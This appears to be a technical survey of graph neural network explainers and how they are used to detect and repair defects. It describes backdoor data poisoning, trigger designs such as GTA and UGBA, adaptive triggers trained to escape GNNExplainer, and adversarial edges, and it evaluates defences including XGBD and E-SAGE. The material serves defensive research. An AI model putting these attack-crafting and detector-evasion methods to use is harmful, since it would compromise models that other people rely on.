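# Using explanations of graph neural networks to find and repair backdoors, bias and other defects

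## Graph neural networks, their explanations and the defects they may reveal

A graph neural network (GNN) processes data made up of nodes and the links (edges) between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds; in a social network, they are people and friendships; in banking, they are accounts and payments. Each node also has features, such as an atom's type or a person's age. The network computes a representation of each node (a list of numbers) by repeatedly combining it with those of the node's neighbours, then uses the results to make predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists financial analysis, traffic prediction and drug discovery among the applications of GNNs.

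The output of a GNN does not show which nodes, links or features it depended on. An explainer is a method that scores these for a trained GNN, and the high-scoring part of the graph is the explanatory subgraph. If that subgraph should be irrelevant to the output, the explainer may have found a defect. Whether it has depends on the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model actually used. One can then try to repair the defect, which means changing the data, the input or the model to remove it while keeping ordinary accuracy.

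### Message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. In each layer of the network, every node collects the current representations of its neighbours, pools them and updates its own. Dai and colleagues write the update as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is simply its input features. In the graph convolutional network, one of the most popular designs, the two functions amount to a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, which the layer multiplies by learned weights and passes through a non-linear function.

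In a small example graph, nodes A, B and C form a triangle, C also links to D, and D links to E. Each node has a single number as its feature, which is 12 for E and 0 for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, every layer replaces a node's number with the plain average over the node and its neighbours, with no learned weights.

| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
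| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 3.33 |
| E | 12 | 6 | 5 |

E's number reaches D in the first layer and C in the second. It would need a third layer to reach A. A model with $k$ layers therefore uses only nodes within $k$ links of the node it classifies. This neighbourhood is called the node's computation graph, and an explainer has to search only within it.

Node classification predicts a label for one node in a large graph. Suppose the last step of the toy model turns a node's final number $v$ into a probability of $0.4 + 0.2v$ that the node is "suspicious". C then scores 0.6 and is labelled suspicious, while A scores 0.4 and is not. Graph classification predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. The model then needs a further step before it classifies, called the readout, which combines all the node representations into one, for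 example by taking their average or maximum.

### How the main explainers work

In the toy graph it is easy to see that C owes its label to E, by way of D. Real models have learned weights, many features per node and thousands of links. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, gave the first general method for them. They look for a small part $G_S$ of the computation graph, with features $X_S$, that shares as much information as possible with the prediction $Y$:

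$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

MI stands for mutual information and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the trained model no longer changes, $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the task comes down to finding the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain of its answer. Trying every subgraph is hopeless because their number grows exponentially with the number of links. GNNExplainer instead gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights by gradient descent. For a predicted class $\hat y$ the working objective is

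$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X = X_c\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained GNN, $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph (a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link), and $X_c$ holds the features of its nodes. $M$ is the learned mask, $\sigma$ maps each entry of $M$ to a weight between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. One penalty keeps the total weight small and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The method then drops the links with low weights and keeps the rest as the explanatory subgraph.

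A second mask does the same for features. Setting masked features to zero would make the method overlook features that are informative when their value is zero or close to it, so Ying and colleagues fill masked features with values drawn from the data instead.

The GNNExplainer paper tests the method on synthetic graphs whose correct explanations are known in advance. In one dataset, 80 five-node "houses" were attached to a random graph of 300 nodes and each node was labelled by its place in a house, so the correct explanation was the links of the house. Over four datasets of this kind, GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. The paper also proposes the method for debugging GNNs. It acknowledges that the derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy, but reports that the masks are good in practice. A more practical drawback is that the optimisation has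 to be run from scratch for every prediction.

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, removed that cost. Their PGExplainer trains one small network to predict the masks for all graphs. It keeps the mutual-information objective but treats each link as a separate coin toss, with its own probability of belonging to the explanation. The small network computes the score behind that probability from $z_i$ and $z_j$, the representations that the GNN itself has produced for the two ends of the link:

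$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j])$$

The parameters $\Psi$ are the same for every link in every graph. In node classification the network also receives the representation of the node in question, because a link can matter to one node's label and not to another's. A coin toss has no gradient to train on, so PGExplainer replaces it with a soft draw,

$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\big((\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

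in which $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the "temperature" $\tau$ controls how close the result comes to a clean 0 or 1. Training feeds these softened graphs to the GNN and adjusts $\Psi$ until the predictions match the original ones. After that, a new graph needs only a single pass. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. But PGExplainer scores links and leaves features alone, so a defect that sits in a node's features is out of its reach.

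Both methods evaluate links one at a time and then assemble a subgraph, which may be disconnected. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) objected in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* that this ignores how parts of a graph act together. Their method, SubgraphX, searches over connected subgraphs instead. It starts from the whole graph and prunes one node at a time, keeping the largest connected piece whenever the graph splits, until the subgraph is small enough. It selects the nodes to prune using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many pruning sequences and returns more often to those that have given better results.

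What counts as paying off is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ is one player, and each node outside it is another:

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all players, $f$ is the GNN's predicted probability, and the sum runs over every coalition $S$ of the other players. The value is the average rise in the predicted probability when the subgraph joins a coalition. Computing the exact sum took more than ten hours in one test, so SubgraphX considers only nodes that the GNN's layers can reach from the subgraph and samples 100 coalitions. It represents an absent node by setting the node's features to zero and keeping its links, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure.

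SubgraphX is more accurate than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but slower. On 50 molecules of about 25 atoms each, Yuan and colleagues found that removing SubgraphX's explanations changed the prediction by 0.55 on average, against 0.19 for GNNExplainer's and 0.18 for PGExplainer's. SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer 16 seconds and PGExplainer 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. SubgraphX's search tree also grows exponentially with the size of the graph, and the experimental survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) rules the method out for large graphs for this reason. However, SubgraphX needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor without access to the weights could still run it.

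Integrated gradients is older than the other three and did not start with graphs. The obvious way to score an input feature is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this goes wrong. Picture an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy is to add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

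$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the credit for $x$ is now 1, as it should be. More generally, the credits of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 steps along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral.

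For a molecule, the baseline can be a graph with the same bonds but blank atoms. *MolLedger* (2026), a study of drug-property prediction, used this baseline with 256 steps. The method is harder to apply to links because a link is either present or absent, and Ying and colleagues doubted that gradients suit such inputs at all. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) applies the method by multiplying each message by a number that goes from 0 to 1, which produces links that are "partially present". In a GNN with several layers, partially present links in the upper layers weaken the gradients that reach the lower ones, so the scores are systematically too low for information that travels a long way.

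Explanations can also be counterfactual, model-level or built into the GNN. A counterfactual explainer looks for links whose removal would change the prediction, whereas GNNExplainer looks for links that suffice to preserve it. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, argue that the first approach tends to return too little and the second too much, and they optimise for both criteria at once. A model-level explainer such as XGNN generates a graph pattern that maximises the score of a class without reference to any input. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, caution that such a pattern may not exist in the real world. A self-explainable GNN outputs an explanatory subgraph with each prediction, so it needs no separate explainer afterwards.

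### Fidelity and infidelity

Outside planted datasets, people often disagree on what the right explanation is. One example is MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Ying and colleagues counted carbon rings among the structures that GNNExplainer had correctly found. Luo and colleagues counted the same rings as errors, because rings occur in both classes of molecule, and accepted only the attached nitrogen groups (NO₂ and NH₂) as correct. A year later, Yuan and colleagues again treated the rings as correct and credited SubgraphX with finding them. All three judgements were based on chemistry, which is not enough to determine what a particular trained model used.

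Fidelity and infidelity avoid the problem by testing an explanation on the model itself. Let $f(G)_{\hat y}$ be the probability that the GNN gives to its predicted class $\hat y$ on graph $G$, let $S$ be the explanatory subgraph, and let $G \setminus S$ be the graph without it. Averaged over $N$ graphs,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{\hat y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{\hat y_i}\big]$$

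$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i)_{\hat y_i} - f(S_i)_{\hat y_i}\big]$$

High fidelity means that the subgraph was necessary for the prediction, and low infidelity means that it was sufficient. Both measures depend on the subgraph's size, since a tiny subgraph is unlikely to be sufficient for the prediction. *FlowX* (2022) therefore compares explainers only at similar sizes.

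In the five-node graph, the same explanation can get different infidelity scores depending on how the rest of the graph is removed. Suppose the links C–D and D–E explain C's label. Without them, C's final number is 0 and its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so fidelity is 0.2. If only those two links are kept, C loses its neighbours A and B, whose zeros diluted the average, and its number rises to 2. Its probability becomes 0.8, higher than with the full graph, so infidelity is −0.2. If one instead blanks the features of A and B but leaves their links in place, as SubgraphX would, C's probability stays at 0.6 and infidelity is 0.

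Papers also name these metrics inconsistently. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) uses "fidelity" and "infidelity" as defined above. *FlowX* calls infidelity "Fidelity−". *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) does the same, calls fidelity "Fidelity+", and combines the two into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of fidelity and one minus infidelity. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), "fidelity" is again the fall after removal. But in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026), "Fidelity" means fidelity minus infidelity, which *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) calls the "explainability score". The reported "fidelity" of the toy explanation with deleted links could therefore be 0.2 or 0.4,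 depending on the definition.

Metrics can also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. Tan and colleagues score sufficiency by the probability that remains when only the subgraph is left, so higher is better, whereas lower infidelity is better. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check each formula.

### Four defects

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that makes the model give a chosen label whenever a trigger is present. The trigger is a small subgraph or feature pattern. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, describe the usual recipe. The attacker picks a fraction of the training graphs, inserts the trigger $\Delta$ into each and changes their labels to the target $y_t$. The victim trains on the mixture, and the finished model satisfies

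$$f(G + \Delta) = y_t, \qquad f(G) = y$$

where $y$ is the correct label of the clean graph. The second equation is what makes the defect hard to notice: on clean inputs the model is as accurate as before. Attackers measure the first by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the chosen label. They get their opening when a model's owner hands training to an outside company, downloads a ready-made model or collects data from the internet.

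Early attacks inserted the same subgraph everywhere as a trigger, or drew triggers from one random generator. The Graph Trojaning Attack instead trains a generator alongside the model to tailor the trigger to each graph. This makes the attack harder to detect by looking for one recurring pattern. In node classification, message passing also limits the trigger's effect to nodes no more links away than the model has layers.

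An adversarial edge is a link that an attacker adds to or removes from a graph after training to change a prediction. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and exploits what it has already learned. In the toy graph, A has a probability of 0.4, which is below the threshold. With an added link from A to E, A's number after two layers is 1.75 and its probability is 0.75, so the model now classifies A as suspicious. Explainers can also help attackers. Luo and colleagues warned that their own method exposes GNNs to attack because it identifies the subgraphs whose disturbance changes the prediction most.

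A GNN can come to rely unfairly on a sensitive attribute without any attack. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not depend. Dai and colleagues note that GNNs can magnify bias already present in the training data. Message passing is one way this can happen. Even if someone deletes the attribute from every record, the neighbours' other features can reveal it when people mostly befriend members of their own group.

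Two measures are in common use. Write $s$ for the attribute, with values 0 and 1, $\hat y = 1$ for a favourable prediction and $y = 1$ for a person who in fact merits it. The statistical parity difference compares how often the two groups receive the favourable prediction:

$$\Delta_{SP} = \big|P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s=1)\big|$$

The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison among deserving people only:

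$$\Delta_{EO} = |q_0 - q_1|$$

where $q_g = P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = g,\ y = 1)$ is the share of deserving people in group $g$ who receive the favourable prediction.

The two measures, $\Delta_{SP}$ and $\Delta_{EO}$, can disagree. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes $\Delta_{SP}$ equal to 0.2. If 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, and the lender approves 56 and 35 of these, the approval rate among those who would repay is 70% in both groups and $\Delta_{EO}$ is zero. Whether the lender is unfair depends on which measure one thinks appropriate. Neither measure shows how a gap arose, so an explanation would have to show whether it came from the attribute itself, from the neighbours or from a feature correlated with the attribute.

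An accidental shortcut is a pattern that happens to correlate with a label in the training data and that the model uses instead of what its designers intended. Sundararajan and colleagues found one in a text model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, where the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Accidental shortcuts differ from backdoors mostly in origin, since *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* also describes triggers as shortcuts in the model's decisions. But with an accidental shortcut, nobody knows in advance that one exists, and there is no attack success rate to show that a repair has worked.

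### Three views of what explanations are worth

Optimists expect explanations to reveal such defects. A trigger has to be small and decisive to work, and explainers search for small, decisive subgraphs. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* builds a detector on the expectation that a trigger is more strongly tied to the prediction than natural patterns are. Dai and colleagues suggest that people could also use explanations to debug a model against adversarial attacks and to check whether its predictions are biased.

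An opposing view is that explanations can misrepresent the model. In a test molecule from *WOMBAT* (2026), integrated gradients gave an atom outside the true pattern more credit than two atoms inside it. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), ordinary fidelity scores ranked a wrong explanation above the right one. If such errors are common, an auditor may investigate a defect that the model does not have, or clear a defective model.

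A third group of researchers looks for defects using signals other than explanations. Yang and colleagues mention watching for odd predictions, running statistical tests for triggers and inspecting a model's weights and internal representations. Such a detector can reject a poisoned graph without identifying which links form the trigger. Its task is therefore simpler than an explainer's, but its output is less useful to someone who wants to remove the trigger and keep the rest of the graph.

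The disagreement is sharpest over whether explanations can withstand attackers and guide repairs. An attacker who expects an explainer to be used can try to design a trigger that it will not mark. Even a correct explanation is not enough on its own to work out how to change the model so that the defect does not return.

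## The case that explanations expose backdoor triggers

The case depends on triggers being small and decisive. A large trigger would be easy to notice in the data, and a weak one would fail because a triggered graph still contains most of the natural evidence for its correct label. Ordinary predictions don't have to come from one small, decisive part of the graph. A model may classify a molecule as mutagenic because of several groups of atoms that each add a little to the score.

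*XGBD* (Guan, Du and Liu, 2023) describes attribution as sparse for triggered graphs and dispersed for clean ones. If an explainer marks four links, for example, they should account for nearly all of the prediction in a triggered graph but only part of it in a clean one, where the rest of the graph also matters. A defender can use this difference to detect triggered graphs, then delete the marked links to try to remove the trigger. Detection can still work if some of the marked links are wrong, but deletion fails if the explainer misses enough of the trigger to leave it working.

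The argument assumes that the model has learned the trigger. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* reports a small GNN, with 4,611 parameters, in which the attack success rate was still low when accuracy on clean graphs peaked. Stopping training at that point would have almost completely prevented the attack. In a GNN with 27,973 parameters, the attack success rate and clean accuracy peaked at nearly the same time. The argument also assumes that the evidence in a clean graph is spread out, which is not always true. A clean molecule whose label depends on a single nitrogen group would look much like a triggered one.

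### Explainability score and edge deletion

The same 2022 paper proposed the first backdoor detector for GNNs. It gives each graph an explainability score, which is fidelity minus infidelity. For a single graph $G$ with explanatory subgraph $S$, the probability for the whole graph cancels out:

$$\mathrm{ES}(G) = \big[f(G)_{\hat y} - f(G \setminus S)_{\hat y}\big] - \big[f(G)_{\hat y} - f(S)_{\hat y}\big] = f(S)_{\hat y} - f(G \setminus S)_{\hat y}$$

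The score therefore compares the predicted class's probability given only the marked links with its probability given everything else. It is close to 1 when the marked links are sufficient and necessary for the prediction. The following example uses invented numbers for one triggered and one clean graph.

| | Triggered graph | Clean graph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the whole graph | 0.98 | 0.90 |
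| Probability without the marked links | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Probability with only the marked links | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Fidelity | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Infidelity | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Explainability score | 0.81 | −0.15 |

The defender needs a clean validation set, which is a small collection of graphs known to be free of triggers. The detector flags every incoming graph that scores higher than all the graphs in this set. If the highest score in the set were 0.40, the detector would flag the triggered graph in the table and accept the clean one.

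This rule should produce few false alarms. If the validation set holds 50 graphs from the same source as the incoming ones, a new clean graph has only a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all of them. But the boundary depends only on the highest-scoring validation graph, so one clean molecule with unusually concentrated evidence could push the boundary above the scores of most triggered graphs. Enlarging the validation set makes this more likely.

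The detector uses integrated gradients to score the links. These scores are continuous, so it also needs a rule for how many links to mark. Marking too few would leave part of a large trigger in place, and marking too many would damage the natural graph around a small one. The defender does not know the trigger's size, but the distribution of the scores offers a clue. With a small trigger, a few links score far higher than the rest. With a large trigger, many links share the importance and their scores are closer together. The coefficient of variation measures this spread:

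$$c_v = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the link scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The method keeps $c_v$ between 0 and 1 and uses it as the share of links to leave unmarked. This is only a rule of thumb, because the two quantities tend to rise together but need not be equal. Suppose 80 of a graph's 100 links belong to the trigger, and these score 1 while the others score 0. Then $\mu$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $c_v$ is 0.5. The method would mark 50 links and leave 30 of the trigger's links in place.

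After flagging a graph, the method deletes the marked links and reruns the model on the rest. On MUTAG, with triggers a fifth the size of an average graph and 5% of the training graphs poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 0.77 to 0.05, and in some other settings it fell to 0. The defence slightly reduced accuracy on clean graphs, for example by 0.04 on AIDS, a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. The paper attributes the small loss to the evidence for a graph's label being spread across its links. If the detector flags a clean graph by mistake and deletes some of its links, the others usually still support the correct label.

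These results are good evidence that the explanations had located much of the trigger, since deleting the wrong links would have left the attack working. But the defence changes only the input graphs. The backdoor stays in the model, so the defence has to check every incoming graph for as long as the model is in use. Removing the backdoor would require retraining or unlearning.

Most of the triggered graphs that the detector missed were sparse. Every link in a sparse graph matters to the prediction, so deleting a few does more damage and changes the output whether or not they belong to a trigger. In a very small graph, the trigger may be almost the whole graph. *DMGNN* (2024), a later defence, searches for triggers with counterfactual explanations. It notes that one graph can have several of these, so they may not be enough to remove the whole trigger.

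### XGBD: detection without clean validation data

Someone who downloads a dataset from the internet may have no graphs known to be clean. XGBD is meant for defenders in this situation, who want to find the triggered graphs in a suspect training set before training the model they will deploy.

XGBD starts by training a helper model on the suspect data. For each graph, the ordinary loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the graph's label, so a confident and correct prediction has a loss near 0. XGBD replaces this with what Guan and colleagues call a trap loss:

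$$L_{\text{trap}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \gamma)^2\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, training pulls the loss of each graph towards 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for its label, so the helper model remains unsure about most graphs. Triggered graphs are expected to reach a loss near 0 because triggers are easy to learn. The formula does not guarantee this, since it penalises a loss of 0 as much as a loss of 1. Any gap between triggered and other graphs has to arise during training, so the case for the trap loss is purely empirical.

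An explainer, SubgraphX by default, then extracts a small explanatory subgraph from every training graph. XGBD adds the subgraph's immediate neighbours in case the explainer has missed part of the trigger, and passes the expanded subgraph back through the helper model. XGBD flags the graph if the loss is at most 0.00001, which means the helper model gives the label a probability of at least 0.99999 from the expanded subgraph alone. When Guan and colleagues plotted the losses for one set of graphs, every triggered subgraph had a loss below 0.005, and more than 99% of the clean ones had a higher loss.

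The subgraph's size limit must be large enough to fit the trigger but too small to fit all the evidence in a clean graph. Guan and colleagues set it to 4 for MUTAG and AIDS and to 6 for ENZYMES, a dataset of protein structures. Their triggers were a fifth the size of an average graph, or about 4, 3 and 7 nodes for the three datasets. The limits nearly match the trigger sizes, which a real defender would not know. However, XGBD also performed well in a further test on MUTAG with triggers of 15% to 40% of the graph, so an exact match may not be essential.

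The main experiment used three attacks. BadGraph inserts the same randomly generated subgraph into all the victim graphs. ExA uses an explainer to find the most important nodes of each graph and replaces them with the trigger. GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack) uses tailored triggers. The table compares XGBD's results with those Guan and colleagues obtained using the explainability score. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered graph as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

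| Dataset | Attack | XGBD accuracy | XGBD AUC | Explainability score accuracy | Explainability score AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | BadGraph | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| MUTAG | ExA | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MUTAG | GTA | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| AIDS | BadGraph | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| AIDS | ExA | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| AIDS | GTA | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
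| ENZYMES | BadGraph | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| ENZYMES | ExA | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| ENZYMES | GTA | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because Guan and colleagues poisoned only 10% of the training graphs, so a detector that flags nothing would score 0.90. Against BadGraph on AIDS, XGBD's accuracy was 0.93, which means it made seven errors per 100 graphs instead of ten. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the ten triggered graphs XGBD found. It could have found only three, if all seven errors were missed triggers, or all ten, if they were all false alarms.

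AUC does not depend on the share of triggered graphs, and by this measure XGBD does well on MUTAG and ENZYMES. It is weaker on AIDS, where ranking graphs by their training loss, without any explanation, gave an AUC at least as high against all three attacks. Over all nine tests, XGBD averaged an AUC of 0.87 and the loss-based ranking averaged 0.81.

The poor results for the explainability score also need careful interpretation. Its accuracy of 0.44 on MUTAG implies many false alarms, since missed triggers can account for at most 10 of the 56 errors per 100 graphs. But Guan and colleagues changed the original 2022 method by scoring links with GNNExplainer instead of integrated gradients. They also took the validation graphs from the test data, although the task was to find triggers in the training data. A model is often more confident on graphs it has trained on, which could have pushed clean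 training graphs over the boundary.

An ablation, in which Guan and colleagues added the parts of XGBD one at a time, gives the best evidence that explanations contribute something.

| Parts in use | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss only | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| With explanatory subgraph | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| With neighbour expansion as well | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| With trap loss as well | 0.98 | 0.94 |

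The explanatory subgraph accounts for 0.11 of the total AUC gain of 0.13. The later additions change AUC little, and their effect could be noise, given the standard deviation of 0.08 in the last row.

SubgraphX ranked best of three explainers on average, with PGExplainer close behind. However, the figures used for this ranking may contain a copying error. The AUC values against ExA and GTA are identical on MUTAG and ENZYMES, both for GNNExplainer (0.80 and 0.85) and for PGExplainer (0.81 and 0.92), though this could be a coincidence.

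The explainers differ much more clearly in speed. On ENZYMES, XGBD took about 88 seconds per graph with SubgraphX, 6 seconds with GNNExplainer and 1 second with PGExplainer. Checking all 600 graphs one after another would take more than 14 hours with SubgraphX and about 11 minutes with PGExplainer. Guan and colleagues say XGBD is limited by its speed and by the lack of an automatic way to choose the loss threshold.

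### Pruning links around a single node

In node classification, an attacker usually attaches a few new nodes to the target node. On a social network, these could be fake accounts that befriend the target, which is much easier than taking over the target's own account. The defender can then disable the trigger by cutting the link between the new nodes and the target, so the explainer only needs to find that link.

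Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, use integrated gradients to find that link. They observed that when a trigger was present, the score of the most important link rose sharply, and that this link was typically the one the attacker had added. E-SAGE removes the highest-scoring link if its score exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which depends on the number of links, $d$, of the target node:

$$\beta = 0.45 + \frac{0.35}{1 + e^{1.2(d - 3.5)}}$$

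The threshold is about 0.78 for a node with one link and 0.45 for a node with ten. Nodes with few links get a higher threshold because each of their links is naturally important and losing one does more harm.

E-SAGE has to rerun the explainer after each removal because one decisive link can make others look unimportant. When an attacker attached several subgraphs to the same node, the explainer gave some of the added links low scores until E-SAGE had removed the more important ones. A single explanation can therefore miss a trigger that would have been decisive on its own.

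The comparison method in the table below cuts links between nodes with dissimilar features, on the assumption that fake nodes do not resemble their targets. The UGBA attack is designed to defeat that method with triggers that resemble the nodes they are attached to. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over three types of GNN.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Cutting dissimilar links | E-SAGE |
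|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 95.0% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Cora | UGBA | 80.1% | 75.8% | 6.1% |
| Pubmed | GTA | 90.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 93.2% | 92.9% | 6.4% |
| Flickr | GTA | 98.6% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.1% |

Against GTA, the simpler method is faster and does nearly as well on two of the three datasets, so the argument for explanations depends on UGBA. UGBA can make its nodes look ordinary, but it still has to change the prediction, and integrated gradients measure that influence. In the UGBA test on Cora, accuracy also rose from 15% to 80%, so most of the attacked nodes got their correct labels back. Some of the remaining 6% attack success may not be caused by the trigger, because the formula counts every test node that receives the attacker's label, including any that truly belong to that class.

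The drawback appears on small, sparse graphs, as it did with the explainability score. On clean models, E-SAGE reduced accuracy on Cora from 82.9% to 77.7% and left it practically unchanged on Pubmed and Flickr. Cora's nodes have 3.9 links on average, compared with 10.1 for Flickr's.

E-SAGE also lowered the success of a modified UGBA that attached two or three triggers to one node. But the algorithm stops after removing about a quarter of the node's links. A node with four natural neighbours and three triggers has seven links, and E-SAGE would remove at most two, leaving at least one trigger attached.

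### Seven metrics and a vote

Guan and colleagues show example molecules in which the explanatory subgraph closely matches the trigger. But *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Captum's explainer and found that none consistently revealed enough of the trigger. The explanatory subgraphs usually mixed trigger nodes with clean ones.

The paper proposes a detector that combines seven metrics to look for other signs of a trigger in the explanation and in the process that produced it. If a trigger is an unusually simple reason for a prediction, GNNExplainer should find an adequate explanation unusually fast, even if its final subgraph is imperfect.

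| Metric | What it measures | Expected value for a triggered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | How sure the model is of its prediction | High |
| Explainability score | Fidelity minus infidelity | High |
| Connectivity | How well connected the explanation is | High |
| Subgraph node degree variance | How much the number of links per node varies within the explanation | High |
| Node degree variance | The same variation in the whole graph | High |
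| Elbow | The step at which GNNExplainer's loss stops falling quickly | Early |
| Curvature | How far the loss has fallen by that step | High |

Node degree variance can be computed without an explanation. It is on the list because inserting a trigger adds links to some nodes and not others.

Elbow and Curvature can differ from their clean values in either direction, depending on the trigger. With small triggers, the loss levelled off later than for clean graphs, not earlier as expected. The detector therefore measures how many standard deviations each of these two metrics lies from its average in the clean validation set. This correction helped in the experiments, but it weakens the original reasoning, because for small triggers the detector relies on an observed difference that contradicts the idea that triggers are always easier to explain.

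Each metric counts as one vote if its value is above the 75th percentile of the clean validation set, or below the 25th where a low value is suspicious. The detector flags a graph that gets enough votes, and the paper recommends two as the default. About a quarter of clean graphs should get a vote on any one metric. If the seven votes were independent, 56% of clean graphs would get at least two votes and 24% at least three. The votes are not independent, so the true figures will differ, but two votes is clearly a low bar for flagging a graph.

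Unlike XGBD, the detector needs clean validation data. The experiments used 50 validation graphs per test, and 20 gave comparable results. Only five of the metrics are available with PGExplainer or Captum's explainer. Their best F1 scores against random triggers were 0.83 and 0.77, compared with 0.911 for GNNExplainer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged graphs that are triggered) and recall (the share of triggered graphs that the detector flags).

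The evaluation covered 1,786 attacks of six types on six datasets:

- Random attacks (544) insert a randomly generated subgraph.
- Clean-label attacks (808) insert triggers only into graphs that already have the attacker's label, so no label looks wrong.
- Motif attacks (26) use small patterns of three or four nodes that resemble natural structures.
- TRAP (156) uses the model's gradients to tailor changes to each graph.
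- LIN (159) places the trigger on the least important nodes.
- The adaptive attack (93) trains its triggers to escape GNNExplainer.

GTA is missing from the list because of problems with its source code.

Against the adaptive attack, the detector's average F1 score was 0.723, compared with 0.809 against random triggers. Preparing for GNNExplainer made the attack harder to detect but did not defeat the detector. The detector's best average on a single dataset was 0.859, on MUTAG with four votes required. In the paper's reruns of the two earlier detectors, XGBD's average fell from 0.608 against random triggers to 0.392 against adaptive ones, while the explainability score's average barely changed, from 0.537 to 0.569.

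The paper's table shows the seven-metric detector beating both earlier methods in 32 of 34 comparisons, not in 34 of 36 as the paper claims. The other two entries are blank because motif attacks had too little effect on the dense graphs of the two film-actor datasets. Both losses are against TRAP. The count of 32 uses whichever number of votes worked best for each attack and dataset, which a defender could not know in advance. With the recommended two votes throughout, the detector wins 30 of 34, so its advantage is real, though a little smaller than claimed.

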